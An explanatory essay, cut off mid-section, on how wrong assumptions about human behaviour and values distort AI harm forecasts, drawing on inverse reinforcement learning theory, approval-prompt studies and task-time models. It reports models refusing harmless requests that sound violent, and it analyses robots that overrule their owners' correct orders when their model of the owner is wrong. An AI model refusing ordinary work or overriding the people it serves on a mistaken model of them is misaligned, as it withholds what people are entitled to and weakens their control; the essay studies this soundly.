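# How errors in an AI's model of humans corrupt its harm predictions

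## How a prediction of harm depends on a model of people

A harm prediction is an estimate of how likely an action, a product or a piece of advice is to hurt people, and how badly. Engineers make these estimates for aircraft and power stations, and doctors make them for drugs. AI systems now make them for chatbot replies, proposed policies and commands that a software agent is about to run. An AI evaluator is an AI system that judges or forecasts the effects of an action, a design or another AI's output on people.

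Much harm depends on what people do. A wrong dose printed on a label hurts patients who follow it but not those who check with a pharmacist first. Predicting the harm therefore requires assumptions about how many patients read the label, how many check, and how much worse an overdose is for a frail person than for a healthy one. Such assumptions make up a system's human model, which covers how people behave, how they respond, and how events affect them, whether the assumptions are explicit or implicit. A human model can be an elaborate computer simulation or a single sentence in a safety document, such as "the operator will notice the alarm", which people may not recognize as a model.

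A short formula makes the dependence explicit:

P(harm | action) = Σ P(response | action) × P(harm | action, response)

The vertical bar means "given", and Σ means adding up the product over all the ways people may respond. The response term, P(response | action), is how likely each human reaction is. The consequence term, P(harm | action, response), is how likely harm is once people have reacted in that way. The human model supplies the whole response term. It also supplies part of the consequence term, because the same event does different damage to different people. It is also needed to estimate how people would have fared without the action.

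### An operator who corrects a fault

Take a machine with a fault that is harmless if the operator corrects it in time, and that always injures someone if the operator does not. The designers have studied the machine thoroughly and their account of the fault is exact. For the operator they assume a human error probability (HEP), the estimated chance that a person or crew fails at a defined task, of 1 in 1,000. Their forecast for each occurrence of the fault is

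0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.001

Suppose that operators actually fail 1 time in 10. The expected number of injuries per fault is then 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, a hundred times the designers' estimate. If the fault occurs 1,000 times a year across all the machines in service, the designers predict one injury a year when they should predict a hundred. Refining the machine model would not have corrected the prediction, because that model had no error.

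The understatement is this large because the design leaves everything to the operator. Change the example so that the fault injures someone 5% of the time even after a prompt correction. The forecast is now about 0.051 and the truth 0.145, so the same mistake about operators understates the harm less than threefold. Errors in the human model do the most damage to forecasts for systems that look very safe on the assumption that somebody will step in. (The Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in which the assumed pilot response was wrong, give a sense of the stakes.)

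Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, relied on the same kind of safeguard. By default, it used to ask users to approve commands before it ran them, so a dangerous command would do no damage if the user refused it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most commands are probably safe, so this rate alone doesn't show that users miss dangerous ones. But Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. Someone who assumed that reviewers catch 90% of dangerous commands would have predicted that 10% would get through, but 86% did. Anthropic ran the study itself, and the results support a change it was making to its product. The testers' own code was also not at risk, which may have made them less careful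 than usual.

Refusals in that study fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A single rate for how often people catch the problem would not capture this drop, because the response term depends on what people have already experienced.

People also adapt to the system itself. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper on AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, gives the example of a self-driving car that has covered a million miles without a test driver intervening. We can conclude that the car probably fails less than once in a million miles, but only while its surroundings stay the same. If other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, the old mileage no longer supports that conclusion, even though the car has not changed.

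### Harm as a comparison with what would otherwise have happened

So far "harm" has meant an injury, which can be counted. Many effects also need a measure of severity, which depends on the person. Losing $500 might annoy one household but leave another unable to pay its rent. To account for this, we can replace the probability of harm in the consequence term with the expected severity of harm. The human model then has to cover what people value and how much they can bear.

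A bad outcome is still not the same as a harm done by the action. Patients die after treatments that gave them their best chance. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from a definition common in philosophy, on which an action harms a person if that person would have been better off without it. They make it precise by naming a default action for the comparison, such as giving a placebo or following standard clinical practice. For an action a with outcome y, and a default action ā that would have led to outcome y*, the harm is the average, over the possible values of y*, of

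max{0, U(ā, y*) − U(a, y)}

U is the person's utility, a number for how good an outcome is for them. The "max" keeps only the cases where the default would have been better. Averaging again over the action's possible outcomes gives the expected harm before acting.

The main example in "Counterfactual Harm" is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% recover in total. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. A system that compares only outcomes would rate the two treatments equally. But treatment 1 never kills anyone who would have lived without it, while half of the 20% killed by treatment 2 would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1.

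Richens and colleagues also prove that the gain in expected utility over the default always equals expected benefit minus expected harm. With survival counted as 1 and death as 0, that is 0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2. Both gains are 0.3, so the gain alone does not reveal the harm from treatment 2. Recovery statistics cannot separate benefit from harm, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. Separating them requires a causal model, an account of how the outcome comes about.

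The causal model in the medical example is mostly about a disease, but when the action is advice, the model is mostly about a person. Suppose a chatbot tells someone that their chest pain is probably indigestion, and the person stays at home and has a heart attack. The reply harmed them if they would otherwise have called a doctor, but made no difference if they would have ignored the pain anyway. The transcript and the medical outcome are the same in both cases, which differ only in what the person would have done without the reply.

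A drug that helps on average can still harm some patients, so predicting its harm requires a model of how its effect varies between them. Richens and colleagues apply their definition of harm to a model of the drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from randomised trials, in which the effect of a dose varies at random around its average. A dose somewhat below the one with the greatest average effect reduces the expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%. The harm in this model comes from cases in which a patient does worse on the drug than they would have done without it, so a model of one average patient, for whom the drug works, would have predicted no harm.

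Philosophers have proposed other definitions, partly because comparing the outcome with a world without the action gives odd results in some cases. Richens and colleagues argue that a careful causal analysis removes these odd results. They also discuss a rival causal definition, on which an outcome counts as harm when it falls below a default level of wellbeing and another available action would have led to a better outcome. That definition would still require a model of humans, because it also depends on what would have followed from a different action.

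### Judging harm and forecasting it

Someone who asks "How harmful is this?" may want a judgment of how bad a described outcome would be, or a forecast of whether it will occur. A system can be good at judging harm but poor at forecasting it, and tests of AI models often measure only the judging.

*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) puts language models in the position of a manager who can reach a business target by an option that hurts people, or miss it by an option that does not. It also has the models rate which option is more harmful, on a scale where 1 means that the target-reaching option is much worse and 4 is neutral. Human raters averaged 2.14 and the models between 1.07 and 2.99, so both judged the target-reaching option more harmful, as the designers intended. But the scenario specifies the harm, including whether it falls on 5% or 15% of the people concerned,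 so neither the raters nor the models had to work out, for example, how many farm workers a faster harvest would injure.

Scoring rules for chatbot replies often take the human response as given. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), a judge model rates from 1 to 5 how much harm a reply could cause "if read, believed, or acted upon by a user". This is a sensible way to compare replies, but it scores only the formula's consequence term and leaves out the response term. Advice too absurd for anyone to follow can therefore get the same score as advice that half its readers would take.

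A system may judge a request by its wording without predicting the consequences of answering it. *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (Wu, Quan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the risk suggested by a request's wording from the risk of what would follow from answering it. Models often refuse the question "How to kill a Python process?" because it sounds violent, although it is a routine question about stopping a program.

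A method that seems only to judge harm can also contain a forecast of how people will behave. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) compare how well policies reduce harms such as political manipulation. A language model rewrites a short story about the harm as if a set of policies were in force, and a model fitted to lay people's ratings scores both versions for severity, number of people affected and plausibility. The change in the scores represents the harm that the policies prevent. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that this measures perceived rather than actual mitigation, and they intend the method as an early filter before proper policy evaluation. The forecast is made before the scoring, when the language model rewrites the story and so determines how voters, editors and companies react to a rule.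 No separate step checks whether real ones would react that way.

### The kinds of human model

Engineers have built explicit human models for decades. A human performance model is a computational or mathematical model that predicts how fast, how accurately or with what workload people do a task. The simplest are task-time models, which estimate how long a task takes. In the example of the faulty machine, such a model would predict whether the operator can finish before the damage starts. Cognitive architectures are more ambitious programs that simulate the perceiving, remembering and deciding involved in a task, and engineers can use the simulation to predict times and errors. Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a family of methods that estimate how likely people are to fail at a task in a hazardous system. These methods typically produce a human error probability (HEP), which is the number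 that was wrong in the example.

AI research has leaned on a model of choice instead. The noisily rational chooser picks better options more often than worse ones, but not always:

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × value)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", and value is the model's estimate of how good each option is for the person. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the best option. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), a person with β = 0 chooses at random, and as β grows without limit, the person always chooses an optimal option. If two options differ in value by 1, the person picks the better one 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and more than 99% at β = 5.

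*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) justifies the exponential form by assuming only that people do well enough on average, then deriving the probability distribution that adds no further assumptions about them.

Forecasts can be very sensitive to β. The product of β and the difference in value is about 6.9 for an operator who fails 1 time in 1,000 and about 2.2 for one who fails 1 time in 10. So if the values stay the same, cutting β to roughly a third of its assumed size multiplies the expected harm by a hundred.

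The same rule can also be used to infer people's values from their choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots, people compare pairs of answers, and an algorithm infers from their choices how much they value each answer. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, call this rule the standard model of human decision-making and note that practitioners typically fix β at one value for everybody. They object that people's errors are often systematic. Their example is a well-known puzzle about Linda, a former student activist. Most people think it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible. With two options and any non-negative β, the rule never predicts that people will choose the worse one more than half the time. The model therefore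 cannot represent a mistake that most people make, a problem known as misspecification. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) likewise argues that random noise cannot account for all the ways people fall short of the best choice.

The newest kind of human model is a language model that is given a description of a person and produces what that person might say or do. When it is used to test another AI system, it is called a simulated user. Simulated users are appealing partly for ethical reasons. *MHSafeEval* (2026) uses simulated vulnerable users to test AI counsellors because a bad counsellor could hurt real ones. But a simulated person has no β to inspect, and its assumptions are in its training data and instructions. How closely such simulations match real people has to be measured.

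Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and easy to understand. They suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours and requiring the system to be safe under each of them. For the faulty machine, the set might include an operator who never reacts. The safety guarantee would then hold even if the model were wrong about which behaviour in the set an operator would show, but the design in the example would fail the requirement.

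### What AI evaluators do at present

*RiskLens* (2026) surveys several evaluators that work at the design stage. One of them, AHA!, uses a language model to generate examples of how a planned AI system might harm each group of people it affects.

Others test finished models. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, uses an automated agent to test an AI system in long conversations with simulated users and tools, then scores how the system behaved. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it as a major part of its testing for whether models are inclined to sabotage AI research.

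*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a forecast of effects on people. It ran ten models through 48,540 six-turn conversations with simulated teenagers and adults. A judge model checked each conversation for one of 809 behaviours that experts or earlier benchmarks had marked as good or bad for users, such as encouraging people to reason for themselves or discouraging them from seeing friends.

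That design relies on two models of people. The first is the simulated user, which has hidden instructions to provoke a failure and so represents a difficult case more than a typical person. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues warn against reading the failure rates as frequencies in ordinary use. The second is the assumed link between a chatbot's behaviour and a user's wellbeing. The benchmark does not test that link, and the researchers describe its scores as "behavioral proxies for human impact, not downstream outcomes themselves".

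A few evaluators quantify a reply's effect on a person. In *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), a language model with a one-sentence standing instruction reads a chatbot's reply to a simulated student and returns the amount by which the student's psychological state should change. This amount does not depend on the rest of the student's state or history, so the same reply has the same effect after a terrible week as after a good one. This is a strong assumption about people, which the researchers state openly.

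Evaluators also act while a system is in use. In Claude Code's auto mode, an automated check reviews each action before it runs and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) list such checks among the remedies for "mistakes", which they define as harms an AI system causes without knowing that its outputs would lead to them. A harm prediction based on a wrong model of people leads to such mistakes. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to keep the most severe mistakes rare, and they set mistakes aside to concentrate on deliberate misuse and misaligned AI. But the check is itself a harm prediction, and people remain part of the system, since Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks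 in a row or twenty in a session.

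## What theory says about errors in the human model

A model of humans can be right about the average person and still give a badly wrong forecast of harm. The simplest reason is that people differ, and often only the unusual ones get hurt.

### Spread around the average

Suppose a partly automated car hands control back to its driver, and a crash follows if the driver takes more than 10 seconds to respond. A model in which every driver responds in exactly 5 seconds predicts no crashes. Now let response times vary with a long tail of slow responses. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, has this shape. With a median of 4 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.7 on the log scale, the mean is about 5.1 seconds, so the fixed model has the average nearly right. But almost one response in ten comes too late:

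P(T > 10) = 1 − Φ((ln 10 − ln 4) / 0.7) = 1 − Φ(1.31) ≈ 9.5%

T is the response time, and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations from its centre.

A model that includes some spread can still forecast too little harm if the spread is too small. With the same mean but half the log standard deviation, the forecast is 1.8%, about a fifth of the true figure. When language models stand in for people, their answers often vary less than real people's would.

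A model with too little spread understates harms that only unusual responses cause, but its forecast can also be too high when only an unusual response would avoid the harm. If the driver had only 3 seconds, the fixed model would predict a crash every time, although 34% of the lognormal responses would come soon enough to avoid one.

The spread of delays can matter even without a sharp threshold. If the severity of an injury grows with the square of the delay, average severity in this example is 1.63 times the severity at the average delay. If severity is proportional to the delay, the average delay is enough to predict average severity.

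The cause of the spread in response times also matters. Suppose a remote supervisor can take over the car, and the supervisor's response times follow the same distribution as the driver's. Both people miss the deadline in about 0.9% of cases if they are slow for unrelated reasons, but the figure stays near 9.5% if they are slow for the same reason, such as an alarm that nobody can hear. We cannot tell which figure is right from data on drivers alone. Nor can we tell from these calculations how much real drivers vary, and the slow tail is the hardest part to measure because it contains few observations.

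### Choosing the design that looks safest

People usually forecast harm to choose between options. A system that compares ten designs and picks the one with the lowest predicted harm will tend to pick one whose harm it has underestimated, even if its errors average zero across the ten. Suppose the designs are equally harmful and the errors are independent and normally distributed. The system will then pick the design with the most negative error, which is on average 1.54 standard deviations below zero. If each design really causes 100 injuries a year and the errors have a standard deviation of 20, the forecast for the chosen design will average about 69.

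Decision analysts call this error the optimizer's curse. Its expected size grows with the number of candidates, from 0.56 standard deviations for two designs to 3.24 for a thousand. Training an AI system to produce outputs that an evaluator rates as harmless selects in the same way, from a very large number of candidates.

Real designs differ in how harmful they are, which weakens the effect. If true harm varies between designs as much as the errors do, the winner's forecast is too low by 1.09 standard deviations of the error. The winner is also safer than the average design by the same amount, so choosing it still makes sense, but it is a mistake to quote its forecast as the expected harm. Moving every forecast halfway towards the average would remove the bias in this case, but we have to know how large the errors are to know that halfway is right.

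Errors in a human model are seldom independent, because the forecasts all depend on the same assumptions about people. An error that shifted every forecast equally would not affect the choice of design, but some designs rely on people more than others do. In the faulty machine example, the designers predict 0.001 injuries per fault when the true rate is 0.1. Suppose the alternative is an automatic cut-off that needs no operator and fails 1 time in 100. Its forecast of 0.01 looks worse, so the designers reject it, although the design that relies on operators causes ten times as many injuries.

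### Behaviour alone does not reveal values

To forecast how severe a harm will be, an evaluator needs to know what people value. AI researchers often try to infer this from behaviour, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. The method starts with a person's observed policy, meaning what the person does in each situation. It assumes a decision rule that links values to actions, such as the noisily rational chooser with parameter β. From the policy and the rule, it infers a reward function, which gives a number for how much the person values each action or event.

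Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked how well a learner could infer a person's preferences without assuming the person's decision rule. They call this rule a planner, p, which takes a reward function R and returns a policy π. The learner has to find a pair for which p(R) = π. Even if the learner has perfect knowledge of the person's behaviour and surroundings, every reward function fits, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores R and always returns π.

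One might hope to rule out such silly planners by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and they find that the silly explanations do very well. A program that describes the person's behaviour needs only a short addition to describe any of these people:

- someone who wants nothing and just happens to act this way
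- someone who wants to do exactly what they do, and always succeeds
- someone who wants the opposite of everything they do, and always fails

For any sensible explanation of a person's behavior, there is another in which the person has the opposite goals and acts against them. The programs for the two explanations are about equally long, so we cannot use simplicity to tell a person's values from their opposite. The proof assumes a programming language in which operations such as flipping a sign are short, as they are in ordinary languages.

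Someone who loses $200 a week gambling online may enjoy it and think the money well spent, or may want to stop and be unable to. An evaluator could predict every bet and still not know whether blocking the account would harm or help this person. In the formula for harm, the response term would be correct, but the severity in the consequence term would still be unknown. We could ask the gambler, but then we would need an assumption about when people describe themselves accurately. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions changes how people assess their own values.

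Missing causal knowledge does less damage than not knowing what people value. Richens and colleagues point out that we can put an upper limit on harm even without a full causal model. In their medical example, 20% of patients die under either treatment, so at most 20% can have died because of the treatment they received. Behaviour sets no comparable limit on what a person might value. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a system does, under some reward function it falls short of the best achievable reward by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

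The result covers inference from behaviour plus a preference for simplicity, so it does not show that inferring values is hopeless. People regularly judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some further "normative assumptions", which an AI system would need too. They also conjecture, with supporting examples, that the sensible explanation of a person is longer than the silly ones. For example, a full account of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects what people will pay, would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

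Once the decision rule is given, one extra assumption can be enough to determine the reward function exactly. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one such assumption, due to van der Laan and colleagues, which is that the learner knows some policy whose expected reward is zero in every situation. "Doing nothing is worth zero" would qualify, if it were true. A wrong decision rule produces no warning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the method still returns a well-defined reward function when people do not follow the assumed rule, but it may not be the one they really have.

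### When a small error stays small

Practical systems assume a decision rule that is never exactly right. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied whether a nearly correct rule is good enough for inferring rewards. Their learner picks the reward parameters, θ, that make the observed actions most probable under the assumed rule. They measure the rule's error by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the person's real behaviour. The divergence is 0 when the rule gives every action its true probability, and about 6.9 when it gives a 1-in-1,000 chance to something the person always does.

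Hong and colleagues' first theorem is discouraging. For any task with a continuous range of actions, any assumed rule for how people act and any set of observations, they can construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour differs from the rule by as little as you like, but whose values are so far from the inferred ones that the squared error is more than half the largest possible.

The construction gives this person a quirk at exactly the actions in the data. In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and high numbers normally indicate a high θ. This person's θ is close to 0, but they are strongly drawn to a very narrow range of numbers next to 1. A learner that sees a single choice from that range infers that θ is close to 1. Because the range is so narrow, the quirk hardly changes the person's overall behaviour, but the learner would also rarely see such a choice. Hong and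 colleagues therefore think the case is unlikely in practice.

They go on to prove that the error stays bounded if both the real behaviour and the assumed rule are "strongly log-concave". Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. Then

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

where θ̃ is the inferred value, θ* is the true one, and the divergence is averaged over the situations the person actually meets. The constant c measures how sharply behaviour singles out one value of θ. If people with quite different values behave much alike, c is small and the bound allows large errors. The left side is also a square, so reducing the divergence to a hundredth reduces the bound on the typical error only to a tenth.

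The condition can fail in very simple tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which moving up is the best choice when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

Even where the condition holds, the guarantee may be too weak to use. One of their results covers short-sighted people, whose discount factor (the weight they give to a reward one step later) is lower than the learner assumes. It limits the divergence to

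2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

where γ̃ is the assumed discount factor and γ* the real one. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, an assumed factor of 0.98 and a real one of 0.97, the limit comes to 500. A rule that gave a 1-in-1,000 chance to what people always do would pass easily.

The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. In simulated navigation tasks and a lunar landing game, small errors in the assumed rule came with small errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues then collected play from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad, and trained a policy to imitate them. As the researchers gradually moved the assumed rule from near-perfect play towards the imitated play, the learner located the pad more accurately. But the learner had only one number to find, and every step moved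 the assumed rule straight towards the right one. Someone improving a human model in practice may correct one bias and leave another in place.

Hong and colleagues also assume that exactly one reward function fits the data best, which sets aside the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised. They warn that anyone who relies on the bound when its conditions fail could make catastrophically bad inferences without knowing it.

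Other work supports the effort to get the rule right. In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), the learner's inferences were far less accurate when it treated biased people as noisily rational than when it knew their biases. For example, a short-sighted person may settle for a nearby reward because they didn't look far enough ahead to see a better one. A learner that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the distant reward cannot be much better. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies errors in the learner's beliefs about the hidden state of the world. Under the assumptions of its proof, the resulting bias in the estimate shrinks roughly with the square root of that error, so a better model again gives a better estimate.

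### Which wrong assumptions do no damage

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out exactly which mistakes in the decision rule still let a learner infer an adequate reward function. They assume unlimited data, so that any error comes from the rule. The looser of their two standards requires the inferred reward function to have the same best policies as the true one, while the stricter requires it to rank all policies in the same order. A harm forecast needs at least the stricter standard, because it compares an action with a default and both may be suboptimal.

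| What the learner assumes | Mistakes that leave the best policies right | Mistakes that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| People are noisily rational | Any, as long as people take the best action most often and every other action sometimes | A wrong β only |
| People always choose the best action | None | None |

People who usually pick the worse option, as most do in the Linda puzzle, fail even the looser condition.

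A wrong β is harmless here because a learner that infers values from behaviour adjusts them to fit whatever β it assumes. In the example of the faulty machine, the values stayed fixed, so changing β multiplied the expected harm by a hundred. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the inferred values under a closely related decision rule equal the true ones multiplied by the real β and divided by the assumed one. If the real β is 2 and the learner assumes 1, every value is doubled. The ranking stays the same, and predictions of the same choices with the same wrong β are still right. But an evaluator that weighs this person's losses against somebody else's would count this person's losses at twice their true size.

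Errors about how a person discounts the future are much more dangerous. Suppose a person has a discount factor of 0.9. A gain of 90 now and a loss of 100 one step later cancel out for this person, so we cannot tell from their behaviour whether their values include such a pair. An evaluator that uses 0.91 would count the pair as a loss of 1. If the gain and loss were a thousand times larger, the person would still behave the same way, but the evaluator would count a loss of 1,000, which could outweigh everything else.

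Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking, although they had presumed in 2022 that it would give one. They use a distance between reward functions that is 0 when the two functions give the same ranking, 1 when they give opposite rankings and about 0.5 when their rankings are unrelated. If the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, no learner based on the usual decision rules can guarantee a distance below 0.5.

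The same holds for errors about what a person's actions lead to. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal chance. Someone who values A at +10 and B at −10 is indifferent to the action, and so is someone with the reverse values. If an evaluator believes A has a 60% chance, it will rate the action at +2 for the first person and −2 for the second, although the two behave the same way.

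Small errors in the observed behaviour can mislead similarly. A noisily rational person who very slightly prefers tea and one who very slightly prefers coffee both choose tea about half the time. Excluding people with slight preferences does not solve the problem, because a reward function can have large components that cancel out, leaving only small ones to affect choices.

These are worst-case results. A single bad pair of reward functions is enough to defeat a guarantee, so the results do not show that typical errors are large. Knowing something about people's values in advance can rule out the bad pairs. For instance, if only one event carries any reward, a wrong discount factor no longer changes which policies are best.

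This largely explains why Hong and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion about short-sighted people. They assume a single best-fitting reward function and measure how close its parameters are to the true ones. Skalse and Abate object that in most real problems many reward functions fit equally well, and that two numerically close functions can rank options in opposite orders. The experiments had only one unknown number, so gains and losses could not cancel out. The damage from a small error in the decision rule therefore depends heavily on how much the designer already knows about what people might want. Someone designing an evaluator of open-ended advice knows much less about this than someone designing a program to find a landing pad.

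Watching people in several environments may help. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers an expert who acts across a set of environments and is slightly mistaken about the goal. The reward function inferred from this expert transfers about as well as the expert's own behaviour does. That is reassuring if the expert is nearly right in every environment, but much less so if people have a large bias in one of them.

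### A robot that may overrule its owner

A wrong human model can do more damage when a system uses it to decide whether to follow instructions. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyses a robot whose owner gives it an order at every step. The owner knows what they want but sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot has to infer what the owner wants from the orders, and it may disobey them.

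The best possible robot with a correct model of its owner never does worse on average than one that always obeys. The best robot obeys every order only if the owner never makes mistakes. As it learns, it comes to follow only the orders that are actually best. This argument for letting a robot disobey depends entirely on the model being right.

Milli and colleagues prove that a wrong β can change what this robot does. Suppose the robot starts out 80% sure that its owner prefers A to B by one unit of value, and 20% sure of the reverse. The owner orders B. If the robot assumes β = 1, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the owner prefers B to 40%, and the robot still does A. If it assumes β = 2, the probability rises to 65% and it does B. A robot will therefore overrule correct orders if it underrates its owner's reliability, and carry out mistaken ones if it overrates it.

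A cruder robot avoids the problem. It has no prior expectations and adopts the preferences that make the orders most probable. In this example, it does B at either value of β. Milli and colleagues prove that a wrong β never changes this robot's actions, because the error changes the size of the inferred preferences but not their direction. Skalse and Abate later gave this reason in general form. Milli and colleagues also prove that the robot follows the first order whenever at least some preferences it can represent would justify that order, provided the limit on its estimates is large enough.

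The proof covers owners who are noisily rational to some degree, but not owners who make systematic mistakes or robots that have left out something the owner cares about. For example, a robot that manages a patient's medicines might have no way to represent the patient's wish to stay alert enough to drive. If the patient tells it to postpone a sedating dose, the robot can only interpret the order as a mistake.

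Milli and colleagues studied such omissions by simulation, with ten actions per step and preferences that depended on ten features of each action. Robots that lacked some of the features disobeyed too often, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than necessary but eventually did as well as possible. The researchers recommend including too many features rather than too few. They also tested a safeguard in which the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks each one separately to see whether any preferences it can represent would justify it. If too many orders fail the check, the robot keeps obeying. This safeguard helped when features were missing and did little harm when none were.

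We can't infer from these simulations how often a real assistant should disobey. The owners were simulated, and preferences were a simple weighted sum. Each step was also independent of the one before, so the robot could not do anything irreversible.

A strong prior can leave a person with no way to correct the system. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a person and a robot build a structure from blocks, and the person's first move fits either of two goals. If the robot starts more than two-thirds sure of the wrong goal, it builds the wrong structure whatever the person does next. Having the robot assume that the person is more rational does not help, because the person's available moves do not carry enough information.

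### People who change in response

Most of these results treat a person's behaviour as fixed. Hong and colleagues simulated people at different stages of learning a task, but no simulated person moved from one stage to another. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) instead studies how to infer the preferences of someone who is still learning.

The system's own actions can also change how people behave, and so change the data it learns from. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) gives a general theory of this for misspecified models. The system acts, adopts the version of its model that best fits the resulting data, and then chooses the best action according to that version. Some bad choices can persist in this loop because they produce data that seem to justify them. The theory identifies which choices can persist, but not how often real systems get stuck in them.

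Approval prompts could reinforce an error in a system's model of its users. Suppose the model assumes that each user has a fixed level of attention, but attention actually falls as prompts become more frequent. The system sees users miss dangerous commands, concludes that they are inattentive, and asks for more confirmations to compensate. Their attention falls further, and the new data seem to confirm the system's conclusion. Showing fewer prompts would expose the error, but the system has no reason to try this because its model treats attention as fixed.

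## Models of task time, attention and pilot error compared with data

Theory shows how far an error in a human model can spread, but to learn how large such errors usually are, we have to compare the models' predictions with what real people do. Engineers have done this for decades with human performance models, with very uneven results. Models of how long a practised task takes have been accurate, and so have some models of where people look. Models of when pilots make mistakes have hardly been tested properly.

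### Adding up the time a task takes

One of the simplest human performance models is the keystroke-level model. Card, Moran and Newell (1980), in *The Keystroke-Level Model for User Performance Time with Interactive Systems*, proposed it for predicting how long an expert takes to do a given task on a given computer. The analyst lists every small action in the task, looks up a standard time for each and adds up the times. Kieras (1993), in *Using the Keystroke-Level Model to Estimate Execution Times*, recommends these values:

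- pressing a key: 0.28 seconds for a typical computer user
- pointing at something with the mouse: 1.1 seconds
- pressing or releasing the mouse button: 0.1 seconds
- moving a hand between keyboard and mouse: 0.4 seconds
- a routine act of thinking or looking, such as recalling a file name: 1.2 seconds

Kieras works through the example of deleting a file on a Macintosh. An experienced user decides to delete the file, finds its icon, points to it, presses the button, drags the icon to the trash can, releases the button and points back to the original window. Dragging counts as pointing, so there are two acts of thinking, three pointing movements and two button actions:

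2 × 1.2 + 3 × 1.1 + 2 × 0.1 = 5.9 seconds

Card and colleagues tested the model on ten computer systems and reported a prediction error of 21% for individual tasks. That error is low for a method that needs only a description of the design and a table of times.

The model applies to skilled people who make no mistakes. A new user who stops to check every step needs seven acts of thinking instead of two, which raises the total to 11.9 seconds. (Kieras prints 12.6, but his own standard times add up to 11.9.) Kieras says the hardest part of using the model is deciding how many acts of thinking to include. Whiteside, Archer and colleagues studied how people use text editors in their normal work and found that about one keystroke in eight was a deletion. They pointed out that Card and colleagues had ignored errors, given people practice problems and told them how to do the tasks.

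The model also depends on facts about use that it cannot supply. Kieras compares dragging a file to the trash with choosing a new "Delete" command from a menu. Counting only physical actions, the menu takes 4.8 seconds and dragging takes 3.5, or 6.3 if a window is covering the trash can. The better design therefore depends on how often windows cover the trash can, which somebody would have to learn by watching users. Similarly, a keystroke-level estimate for the faulty machine would show how quickly a practised operator could correct the fault, but not how often the operator would notice it.

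### A telephone workstation that turned out to be slower

A much harder test took place at New England Telephone, which was considering new workstations for the operators who handled collect calls, calling-card calls and similar requests. Its parent company, NYNEX, estimated that cutting one second from the average call would save $3 million a year. The new workstation filled its screen faster and needed fewer keystrokes for most types of call, so the company expected it to save time.

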